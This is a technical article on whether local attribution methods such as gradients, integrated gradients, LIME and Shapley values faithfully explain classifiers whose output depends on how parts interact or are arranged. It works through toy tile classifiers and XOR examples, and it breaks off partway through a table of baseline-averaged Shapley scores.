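# Faithfulness of local explanations for classifiers that depend on how parts are arranged

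## Local explanations, surrogate models and what faithfulness means

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A local explanation is an account of why the classifier assigned a particular input to its class. The most common kind is a list of scores, one for each part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or an object. Researchers call this list an attribution, or a saliency map when they draw it over an image as a heat map. A doctor might look at an attribution before acting on a diagnosis, or a loan officer before refusing an applicant.

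A list of scores presents the parts of an input as contributing separately to a prediction, which is not how many classifiers work. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a classifier that distinguishes them must use word order, which is not a property of any single word. Whether an attribution can be faithful to such a classifier depends on what the scores represent, which depends on how the method produces them.

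### The score that an explanation divides up

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called the logit, and convert it into a probability in the final step. The attribution methods below treat one class's score as a function $f$ of the input $x$ and divide $f(x)$, or the difference between $f(x)$ and some reference value, among the parts of the input. The classifier being explained is called the target model.

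Suppose a toy spam filter counts how many times a message contains "free" ($x_1$) and "meeting" ($x_2$), and computes the logit for spam as $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$. A message with four uses of "free" and one of "meeting" has a logit of 5, or a spam probability of about 0.99. This filter is an additive model because its score is a sum of separate contributions.

It is additive only on the logit scale. Deleting every "free" lowers the probability by about 0.95 if "meeting" stays in the message and by 0.50 if "meeting" is deleted too, but it lowers the logit by 8 in both cases. The choice of output therefore matters before any attribution method is applied. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the logit, whereas some of the original papers explain the probability.

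### Gradients and integrated gradients

The input gradient is the oldest and cheapest of the four methods. One runs the classifier forward to obtain the logit, then runs the derivative calculation backward to find how fast the logit would change with each input value:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of input value $i$. For the spam filter, the scores are 2 and −3. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed a saliency map of this kind for one image and one class. Many such maps show the size of the derivative but not its sign, so the viewer cannot tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

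A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, so it can understate how much an input matters where the function has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The gradient there is only 0.034, even though the output is about 0.993 and would be 0 if the input were 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then blends gradually from the baseline to the real input, computes the gradient at each blend, averages, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

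$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all input), and in practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flattened example, with a baseline of 0, the single input receives the full 0.993.

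Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Any smooth path from the same baseline to the same input gives the same sum, but different paths can divide it differently. Researchers usually defend the straight path by listing properties, or axioms, that an attribution should have and showing that only one method has them all. However, other researchers found counterexamples to the first uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides corrected versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a stated class that satisfies a particular list of axioms. Calling it "the" correct attribution without naming those axioms goes beyond what anyone has proved.

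### Masking and the choice of baseline

The two remaining methods remove parts of the input and observe how the output changes, so they need no derivatives. A mask $z$ is a row of zeros and ones with one entry per part, where $z_i = 1$ keeps part $i$ and $z_i = 0$ replaces it with its baseline value. The masked input is $x_z$. Masking in place means that the remaining parts keep their positions, as in painting a patch of a photograph grey.

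The classifier does not determine what should replace a removed part. Researchers use black, grey, the average over the training data, a blurred copy or values from other inputs, and the choice changes the scores even for a model as simple as the spam filter. With an empty message as the baseline, "free" scores 8 and "meeting" scores −3. If the baseline is instead an average message that contains each word once, "free" scores 6 and "meeting" scores 0, because this message contains "meeting" exactly as often as the average one does. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the message with different baselines. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a black baseline must give a black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

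Masking also often produces strange inputs. A photograph with half its patches painted grey may look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output may reflect that strangeness as much as the missing content. One remedy is to fill the gap with values that are likely given the remaining parts. Sarpong and Commey point out that this changes the meaning of the scores, because filling from the baseline and filling conditionally agree in general only when the features are independent of one another, which real features seldom are.

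### LIME and Shapley values

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") to work on any classifier that one can query.

1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw many random masks, and for each one grey out the super-pixels that the mask switches off.
3. Run the classifier on every masked image and record its output.
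4. Give each masked image a weight that falls as it becomes less like the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks, and report its coefficients as the scores.

With an offset added to the linear model, as most later accounts have it, the fit solves

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i.$$

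Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of sampled masks, $d$ is the number of parts, $g$ is the linear model, $\phi_0$ is its offset, and $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ equals $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the masked input and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ parts to have a nonzero score and choose them with a sparse regression before the final least-squares fit. In their version, $f$ is the class probability. For text, the parts are the words in a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order.

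Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. The players here are the parts. For any set $S$ of parts, let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the parts in $S$ are present and the rest sit at the baseline. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

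where $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts, $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out part $i$. The bracket is the change in output when part $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is easier to grasp as a probability. Imagine adding the parts to the baseline one at a time in random order; the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a part makes on arrival. In the spam filter, with an empty message as baseline, "free" raises the logit from 0 to 8 if it arrives first and from −3 to 5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 8.

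Exact calculation requires the output for all $2^d$ sets, about a million for 20 parts. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gave a shortcut called KernelSHAP, which fits the same linear function $g$ as LIME with different weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts that the mask keeps. Fitted over all masks, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weights are largest for masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, and they become infinite at the two extremes, which forces $g$ to match the target exactly on the full input and on the baseline. LIME's weights favour only the neighbourhood of the full input. Two methods can therefore fit the same kind of function to the same classifier and still return different scores.

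### Four explanations as four approximations

Lundberg and Lee proposed treating any explanation of a prediction as a model. A simpler model that stands in for the target model in this way is called a surrogate model. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a surrogate explicitly. A gradient also involves one, though less obviously.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that it does. In their framework an explanation is the function $g^*$ that comes closest to the target on inputs near $x$:

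$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the family of permitted surrogates. The random quantity $\xi$ disturbs the input. Its distribution defines the neighbourhood, and they reuse the letter $\mathcal{Z}$ for it. The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement between $f$ and $g$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over disturbances. All four methods use linear surrogates. They differ in where they compare the surrogate with the target and in whether they compare outputs or slopes.

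| Explanation | Surrogate | Neighbourhood | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Linear in the input values | The input plus random noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | Linear in the scaling of the input | The input scaled by factors between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Linear in the mask | Masked inputs, with more weight near the original | Outputs |
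| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | Linear in the mask | Masked inputs, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |

The surrogates are functions of different inputs. On the spam filter, which is itself linear, the gradient returns the filter's own weights, 2 and −3, which can be used to predict the logit of any other message. The other three methods return 8 and −3, which are the weights multiplied by the word counts in this message. These products predict how the logit changes when words are removed from this message, but without the counts they can't be used to predict the logit of another message. Han and colleagues do not count a function of masks as a true approximation of a function of continuous inputs, because the two have different domains. Their framework also does not cover some popular heat maps, such as Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a network's internal layers.

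They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the target lies outside the family of surrogates, then for any explanation, however accurate on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least the distance between the target and the whole family. The proof finds an input where the surrogate does badly and draws a line to it from $x$. That input may be far from $x$ and of no interest, so the theorem does not show that any particular explanation is bad. It does mean that a claim that an explanation is accurate is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

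### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

An explanation can be convincing even if it misrepresents how the model made its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and assumes it describes the model's real reasoning.

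Asking people whether explanations help them also does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human judgements of quality from any test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

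Fidelity, which is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure, is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Poor fidelity is direct evidence against an explanation, but good fidelity supports faithfulness only under the assumption, spelled out by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful if taken literally, since a lookup table and a formula can agree on every input. The doubt matters less for the four methods here because they use only the target's outputs and derivatives. Two networks that compute the same function therefore receive the same scores, apart from sampling noise, so the scores can at most be faithful to that function.

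Jacovi and Goldberg identify a further assumption behind heat maps, which they call linearity. It holds that some parts matter more than others and that the contributions of different parts are independent. They report it as a premise of the literature without endorsing it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

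Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) quantify faithfulness in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Their measure of consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also receives the same prediction. Shapley values score perfectly on this measure because they always sum to the output minus a fixed constant, so identical lists of values imply identical outputs. The guarantee covers only the total, so Shapley values would still score perfectly if they divided that total among the parts in a quite misleading way. The paper also observes that the region over which a local linear explanation holds often goes unstated, so a reader cannot tell when the explanation applies to another input.

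### The two links

Two links thus connect an attribution to the target classifier, and both must hold. The explanation must describe the surrogate correctly (the explanation–surrogate link), and the surrogate must behave like the target on the inputs that matter to the user (the surrogate–target link).

For a linear surrogate, the explanation–surrogate link holds almost automatically, because the scores are the surrogate's coefficients. This is part of the appeal of linear surrogates, but it can also give false comfort, since an explanation can be exact on this link and fail on the other. For example, the gradient of the flattened function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ is exactly the slope of the tangent line there. At $x = 0.9$ the tangent predicts 0.990 and the function gives 0.989, but at $x = 0$ the tangent predicts 0.96 and the function gives 0. The gradient is correct, but it badly misleads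 a user who wants to know what would happen if the input were absent.

The surrogate–target link can also fail because the surrogate's features cannot express what the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole picture, so a list of present and absent super-pixels cannot express it. A linear surrogate has a related limitation, since its separate scores can hide interactions between parts. Richer surrogates exist, up to whole neural networks, but their explanation–surrogate link is no longer automatic and needs its own check.

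*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single attribution, with no evidence on how the surrogate relates to the target, supports no inference about the target unless one can assume that the decision function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled inputs and showing the user that figure beside the scores. This partly remedies the problem because it tells the user something about the target, at least on inputs like the sampled ones.

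For a classifier that depends on arrangement, it matters which inputs count as "like" the original. The neighbourhoods of all four methods contain inputs with parts nudged, faded or removed, but none with two parts swapped. A surrogate could therefore match the target perfectly on every masked copy of an image and still be wrong about the target's output when the same patches are rearranged.

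## Combination and arrangement are different kinds of dependence

Greying out a patch of a photograph changes which patches are present, while swapping two patches changes only their positions. A classifier may respond to which patches occur together, to their positions, to both or to neither.

### Additive models and interactions

A model is additive if its score is a constant plus a sum of functions that each depend on one part:

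$$f(x) = \phi_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The separate functions can have any shape, so $x_1^2 + e^{x_2}$ is additive although it is not linear.

Two parts interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Function Trees* (2024) gives this definition and an equivalent one, that $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact exactly when the function can be written as a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on $x_j$ and one that does not depend on $x_k$. The standard example of an interaction is a product such as $3x_1x_2$, where raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by $3x_2$. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, stress that interaction is a property of the model and is unrelated to correlation in the data. For example, a spam filter can add up the contributions of "free" and "prize" separately even if the two words often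 appear in the same messages.

When each part is either present or masked, a second difference tests for interaction:

$$\Delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

Here $f(\text{first})$ is the output when only the first part is present. Regrouped as $[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{second})] - [f(\text{first}) - f(\text{neither})]$, $\Delta$ is the effect of adding the first part when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is missing. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. $\Delta$ is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points at these heights.

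The spam filter is additive only on the logit scale, so $\Delta$ is $5 - 8 - (-3) + 0 = 0$ for the logit and about 0.45 for the probability.

With more than two parts, $\Delta$ also depends on what else is in the input. Tsang and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a high cat probability if it finds an ear, a nose and fur. Suppose it outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The second difference for ear and nose is then 1 if the fur is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. A zero in one context does not rule out an interaction in another, and a single pair among 20 parts has $2^{18}$ contexts, or about 262,000. The classifier is additive on all masked copies of the input only if $\Delta$ is zero for every pair in every context.

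### Rearranging the parts

Let $\pi$ be a permutation, meaning a rule that reassigns the parts to places. Write $x_\pi$ for the input $x$ after this rearrangement. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019), a function counts as permutation-invariant if no rearrangement changes its output:

$$f(x_\pi) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

An orderless model gives the same output however the parts of its input are arranged. A model is arrangement-dependent if at least one permutation of at least one input changes its output. One such change is enough to prove arrangement dependence, but a rearrangement that leaves the output unchanged proves little, because a different one might have changed it.

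Orderless models can still combine their parts in complicated ways. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function on sets, with elements from a countable collection, is orderless if and only if it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

The function $\phi$ turns each element into a list of numbers, summing the lists discards the order of the elements, and $\rho$ then transforms the total. If $\rho$ returns a weighted sum of the numbers in the total, the model is additive. If $\rho$ multiplies them or applies a threshold, the elements can interact.

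Additive models can also depend on arrangement. Suppose places $i$ and $j$ hold the values $a$ and $b$. Swapping the values leaves an additive score unchanged only if $f_i(a) + f_j(b) = f_i(b) + f_j(a)$. For this to hold for all values, $f_i$ and $f_j$ must be the same function up to a constant. A linear classifier on raw pixels is additive, but it usually fails this condition because each pixel has its own weight, so shuffling the pixels changes its score.

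### Four tile classifiers

A small example makes it possible to check all of this by hand. An image is a row of four cells that holds one red tile and one blue tile, with the other two cells empty. There are 12 such images. Four classifiers each compute a score for one class:

- **A** gives 0.5 for a red tile anywhere plus 0.5 for a blue tile anywhere.
- **B** gives 1 if both tiles are present anywhere, and otherwise 0.
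- **C** gives 1 if the red tile is directly left of the blue one, and otherwise 0.
- **D** gives 0.5 for a red tile in cell 1 plus 0.5 for a blue tile in cell 2.

Masking a tile leaves its cell empty.

| Image | Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, empty, empty | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| empty, blue, empty, empty | red masked | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| red, empty, empty, empty | blue masked | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
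| empty, empty, empty, empty | both masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, red, empty, empty | tiles swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| empty, red, blue, empty | pair moved one cell right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second difference, calculated from the first four rows, is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$ for A and D and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for B and C. Swapping the tiles changes the output of C and D but leaves A and B at 1. B therefore has only an interaction and D has only arrangement dependence, so neither property implies the other.

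A and B also fit the form in *Deep Sets*. Let $\phi$ count red and blue tiles, so that the sum is a pair of counts $(r, b)$. Then A is $\rho(r, b) = (r + b)/2$ and B is $\rho(r, b) = rb$. Both counts are 1 on all 12 complete images, so A and B agree on those images and differ only when a tile is missing. B's interaction therefore matters only to users who care about incomplete images.

Classifiers that ignore order but let parts interact exist outside toy examples. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) introduced one for text, the deep averaging network. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and passes the average through several nonlinear layers. On a standard set of film-review sentences, it labelled 86.3% correctly as positive or negative, against 83.6% for a version without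 the extra layers. A network that also used each sentence's grammatical structure scored 86.9%. At least on that task, most of the improvement over the simplest model required no information about word order.

### Masking in place never moves a part

In the first four rows of the table, A and D have identical outputs, and so do B and C. Those rows contain every image that masking can produce from red-blue-empty-empty, because masking an empty cell changes nothing. Any explanation computed only from these outputs must therefore be the same for A and D, and the same for B and C. Using more masks, or fitting a better surrogate to the same masks, would not distinguish A from D or B from C.

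This limitation also affects many methods besides LIME and Shapley values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* that 26 explanation methods work by removing sets of features and summarising how the model's behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they measure and how they summarise the result. All of them describe an input by which features remain, and that description doesn't record whether a part has moved. One of the 26 is misleadingly called a "permutation test". It shuffles one feature's values across the examples in a data set, so a patient might receive another patient's age, but it does not rearrange the parts of a single input.

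The argument holds only if the fill is neutral. Some of the 26 methods replace removed features with values from other inputs, which can unintentionally change the arrangement. If a method replaces all four cells with those of a randomly chosen complete image, A still outputs 1, whereas D outputs 0.25 on average. The outputs differ only because the fill puts tiles in new places, so the result mixes the effect of removing a tile with the effect of moving it.

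Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, found the same problem in networks trained to classify sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200. One network learned to detect whether the first two symbols were equal, a second whether any two neighbouring symbols were equal, and a third whether any two symbols were equal. On 1,000 sequences that began with a duplicate, all three almost always gave the right answer. Their ordinary Shapley values were identical, with the credit split equally between the first two symbols and none given to the other six, even though only the third task can be solved without using the symbols' positions.

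Lu and Datta's proposed remedy first describes a sequence with two sets of features, one for which symbols occur and one for the place each symbol occupies. They prove that when all the places are fixed, their method reduces to ordinary Shapley values and every place scores zero.

Whether D is additive depends on what counts as a part. Masking works on whole tiles that stay where they are, and D has no interaction between those tiles. Their encoding treats colour and place as separate variables, and D does have an interaction between these, because the effect of a tile's colour depends on its place.

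### Absolute and relative position

C depends only on where the tiles are relative to each other, while D depends on which cell each tile occupies. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019), which proposes testing explanations on images of simple coloured shapes, distinguishes relative spatial concepts such as "below" and "touching" from absolute ones such as "upper" and "left". Swapping the tiles changes both outputs. Moving the pair one cell to the right keeps their relative position but changes the cells they occupy, so C stays at 1 and D falls to 0.

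Swapping the tiles and moving the pair right do not test for every kind of arrangement dependence. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever the tiles touch, in either order, still outputs 1 after either change, so it gives the same outputs as A and B on the table's complete images. Its output falls to 0 only when the tiles are apart, as in red-empty-blue-empty.

In real training data, absolute and relative position often go together, and a network may learn either. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested this with an experiment much like the tile example. They placed a red and a green block on a small black image, and the class was "red left of green" or "green left of red". In training, the first class always appeared near the top of the image and the second near the bottom. The convolutional networks slid the same small filters across the whole image, then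 kept only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurred. One might expect such networks to have no access to absolute position.

A network without padding, the extra border around an image, scored 100% on test images with the blocks at the same heights as in training. When Kayhan and van Gemert exchanged the heights but kept the left-right order, it scored 0.2%. It had learned the height of the blocks and almost nothing about their order. With the usual border of zeros, exchanging the heights reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 8.4%. The position information comes from the edges of the image. A filter three pixels wide covers an interior pixel from three positions, but without padding it covers the outermost pixel from only one. When they added enough padding to cover every pixel equally, the network scored 89.7% on both test sets. It could no longer use absolute height and learned the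 relative order instead, though imperfectly.

Text classifiers can make the same substitution. The verb in "the surgeons that owe the chef are short" must agree with "surgeons", wherever the sentence begins in the text. Lu and Datta put one punctuation mark or symbol in front of such sentences, which shifts every word by one place but leaves the grammar intact. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fell from 92% to 79%. The larger BERT-Base and BERT-Large lost four or five percentage points.

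### Negation and loose wheels

Everyday examples of "context" often mix combination with arrangement. For example, "not good" is negative and "good, not bad" is positive, but a classifier can get both right without using word order because the phrases contain different words. It could treat "not" and "good" together as negative unless "bad" is also present. To show that a classifier needs order, one has to compare phrases that contain the same words, such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". An orderless classifier must give these two phrases the same score.

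Interaction is necessary even for shorter phrases, at least in an orderless model. If such a model is additive, the word "not" always contributes the same amount, so it cannot both lower the score of "good" in "not good" and raise the score of "bad" in "not bad".

Actual classifiers can fall between B and C. Lu and Datta added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of simple reviews, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie", where "not" follows "good" and should not reverse its meaning. BERT and DistilBERT were almost perfect on the original reviews, but their accuracy dropped to 85% on the positive ones with these additions. With a comma after "good", it recovered to 99% and 96%, and with the phrase at the start of the sentence, both models were again nearly perfect. The errors thus depended much more on "not" being close to the adjective than on which of the two came first. This resembles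 the classifier that responds to touching tiles in either order. Two other models, RoBERTa and StructBERT, made no such errors on the positive reviews.

A well-known example from image classification has a similar ambiguity. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNets, which compute the evidence for each class from each small square patch separately and average it over the image. They observe that for such a model, an image of five unconnected wheels and nothing else would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

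The loose wheels show how a model fails when it only adds the contributions of parts, but they do not isolate arrangement, because the frame and the saddle are missing too. A classifier like B, which required wheels, a frame and a saddle, would reject the five wheels but still accept a dismantled bicycle lying in a heap. Only a classifier that depends on arrangement could reject the heap. Brendel and Bethge make the corresponding distinction between models, pointing out that a bag of local features ignores spatial relations whether or not the final classifier is linear, but that the parts contribute independently only if it is linear.

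Even BagNets are only approximately orderless. Kayhan and van Gemert trained one with 33-pixel patches to classify whether a small picture was at the top left or bottom right of a black image. It succeeded when the picture was close to the image border and failed when the picture was far from it, as expected if the position information came from the border.

### The size of the parts

A BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged, but inside a patch it is an ordinary neural network that can respond to any relation between pixels. If an eye and a beak fit into one patch, their arrangement becomes part of that patch's evidence. Brendel and Bethge's additivity formula accordingly requires masked regions to be more than one patch width apart. Masking them together then changes the logit by the sum of the separate changes. The correct class was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of test photographs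 when BagNets used 17-pixel patches, and for 87.6% when they used 33-pixel patches. Some of that gain may come from relations that fit only into the larger patch, although larger patches also show more of every other kind of detail.

In the tile example, C changes category when the parts grow. Let $g$ be 1 for a pair of neighbouring cells that reads red-blue and 0 for any other pair. Then

$$C(x) = g(x_1, x_2) + g(x_2, x_3) + g(x_3, x_4).$$

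If the parts are two-cell windows, C is additive and treats all windows alike, so it is as simple as A. But the windows overlap, so masking or moving one alters its neighbours. Brendel and Bethge met the same difficulty when they wanted to scramble images while keeping the local features intact.

Cutting the row into separate pairs, cells 1 and 2 and cells 3 and 4, avoids the overlap but makes the result depend on where the tiles are. In red-blue-empty-empty, both tiles are in the first pair, so that pair should get all the credit. In empty-red-blue-empty, the boundary between the pairs separates the tiles. Masking either pair lowers the output to 0, and the second difference between the pairs is 1. The same classifier and division into parts therefore give local evidence in one image and an interaction in the other. Larger windows don't solve this problem for B unless they cover the whole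 row, because its two tiles may be at opposite ends.

Text classifiers use the same device when they count short runs of words, called n-grams, as well as single words. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) adds n-grams to a bag of words to capture some information about local word order efficiently. *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (2014) gives the example of "not good", a pair that could help a classifier recognise a negative review where single words would probably fail. An additive model over word pairs can also distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because only the second contains the pair "not good". Connecting "not" with "good" in "not a good movie" takes a run of three words, and longer constructions need longer runs. If the whole text or image is treated as a single part, every classifier is additive, but the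 attribution is then a single score that doesn't show what in the input mattered.

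## What additive explanations report when parts combine

The four tile classifiers use the red and blue tiles in different ways, but their Shapley values for red-blue-empty-empty are the same. With an empty row as the baseline, each tile's value is the average of what it adds across the two possible orders. In A and D, a tile adds 0.5 whether it is added first or second. In B and C, it adds 0 if it is first and 1 if it is second, which also averages 0.5. The two empty cells score 0 because masking them changes nothing. A user who sees 0.5 for each tile can't tell whether the tiles count separately, whether each needs the other, or whether either would still count in another cell.

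### A measure of fit can detect interaction but not position

Ribeiro and colleagues recommended showing users how well the surrogate fits, but in this example that measure helps with only part of the problem. With the four masked images weighted equally, the best linear surrogate is $0.5z_r + 0.5z_b$ for A and D and $-0.25 + 0.5z_r + 0.5z_b$ for B and C, where $z_r$ and $z_b$ are 1 if the red and blue tiles are present. Both tiles again score 0.5 in every case, but the surrogate fits one pair better than the other.

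| Tiles kept | A and D | Surrogate for A and D | B and C | Surrogate for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Red only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Blue only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The usual summary of such a fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. $R^2$ is 1 for A and D. For each of B and C, the squared errors sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean sum to 0.75, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.25/0.75 = 2/3$.

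A user can infer from a value of 2/3 that the tiles interact. However, the value is the same for B and C, so it does not show that swapping the tiles would change C's output but not B's. D is more troubling because its surrogate matches D's output on every masked image, giving it perfect fidelity under masking in place, even though the red tile would have no effect in cell 2.

$R^2$ also depends on which surrogate is used. KernelSHAP's weights force the surrogate to match the target on the full image and on the empty row. For B and C, its offset is therefore 0, and it predicts 0.5 for either tile alone, where the true output is 0. Its $R^2$ on the same four masks is only 1/3, although its scores are the same as those of the equally weighted fit.

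### AND, OR and XOR

On masked images, B and C behave like a logical AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two other functions, OR and XOR ("exclusive or"), show what else a pair of scores can hide. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is.

With two parts, the Shapley value has a simple form:

$$\phi_1 = \big[f(\text{first}) - f(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta.$$

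The bracket is the effect of the first part on its own, and $\Delta$ is the second difference, which measures interaction. Each part therefore receives its own effect plus half of the interaction. More generally, Shapley values divide the effect of every interaction among $m$ parts equally between them. John Harsanyi proved this in 1963, and *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates it for neural networks. An ear, a nose and fur therefore each get a Shapley value of 1/3 in the cat classifier that needs all three, and they would get the same values in a classifier that adds 1/3 for each.

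At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the formula gives:

- for AND, $0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 0.5$ for each input;
- for OR, $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.5$ for each input;
- for XOR, $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$ for each input.

The scores are the same for AND, where neither input does anything alone, and OR, where either input is enough. Both inputs to XOR score zero, which would normally suggest that they are irrelevant, even though changing either one would flip the output. The scores are zero because each input's own effect and its half of the interaction cancel.

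Integrated gradients require a function that is also defined between 0 and 1. The simplest choices are $x_1x_2$ for AND, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for OR and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ for XOR. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the slopes with respect to each input are $\alpha$, $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - 2\alpha$. Their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which match the Shapley values. Other smooth formulas give the same result if they treat the two inputs alike, because the two scores must then be equal and completeness fixes their sum.

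*Explaining Explanations* (2020) applied integrated gradients to a neural network that represents XOR. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions were identical for the sample with both inputs on and the sample with both off. The paper uses this example to argue for scoring pairs of inputs as well as single inputs.

### A different baseline gives XOR a different explanation

At (1, 0), XOR outputs 1. An additive explanation with a baseline of (0, 0) gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_2$ already has its baseline value. But $x_2$ being 0 matters as much as $x_1$ being 1, since changing either would flip the output.

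One response is to average the ordinary Shapley values over baselines drawn from a distribution, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls random-baseline Shapley. If the four possible baselines are equally likely, the scores at (1, 0) are as follows.

| Baseline | XOR at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
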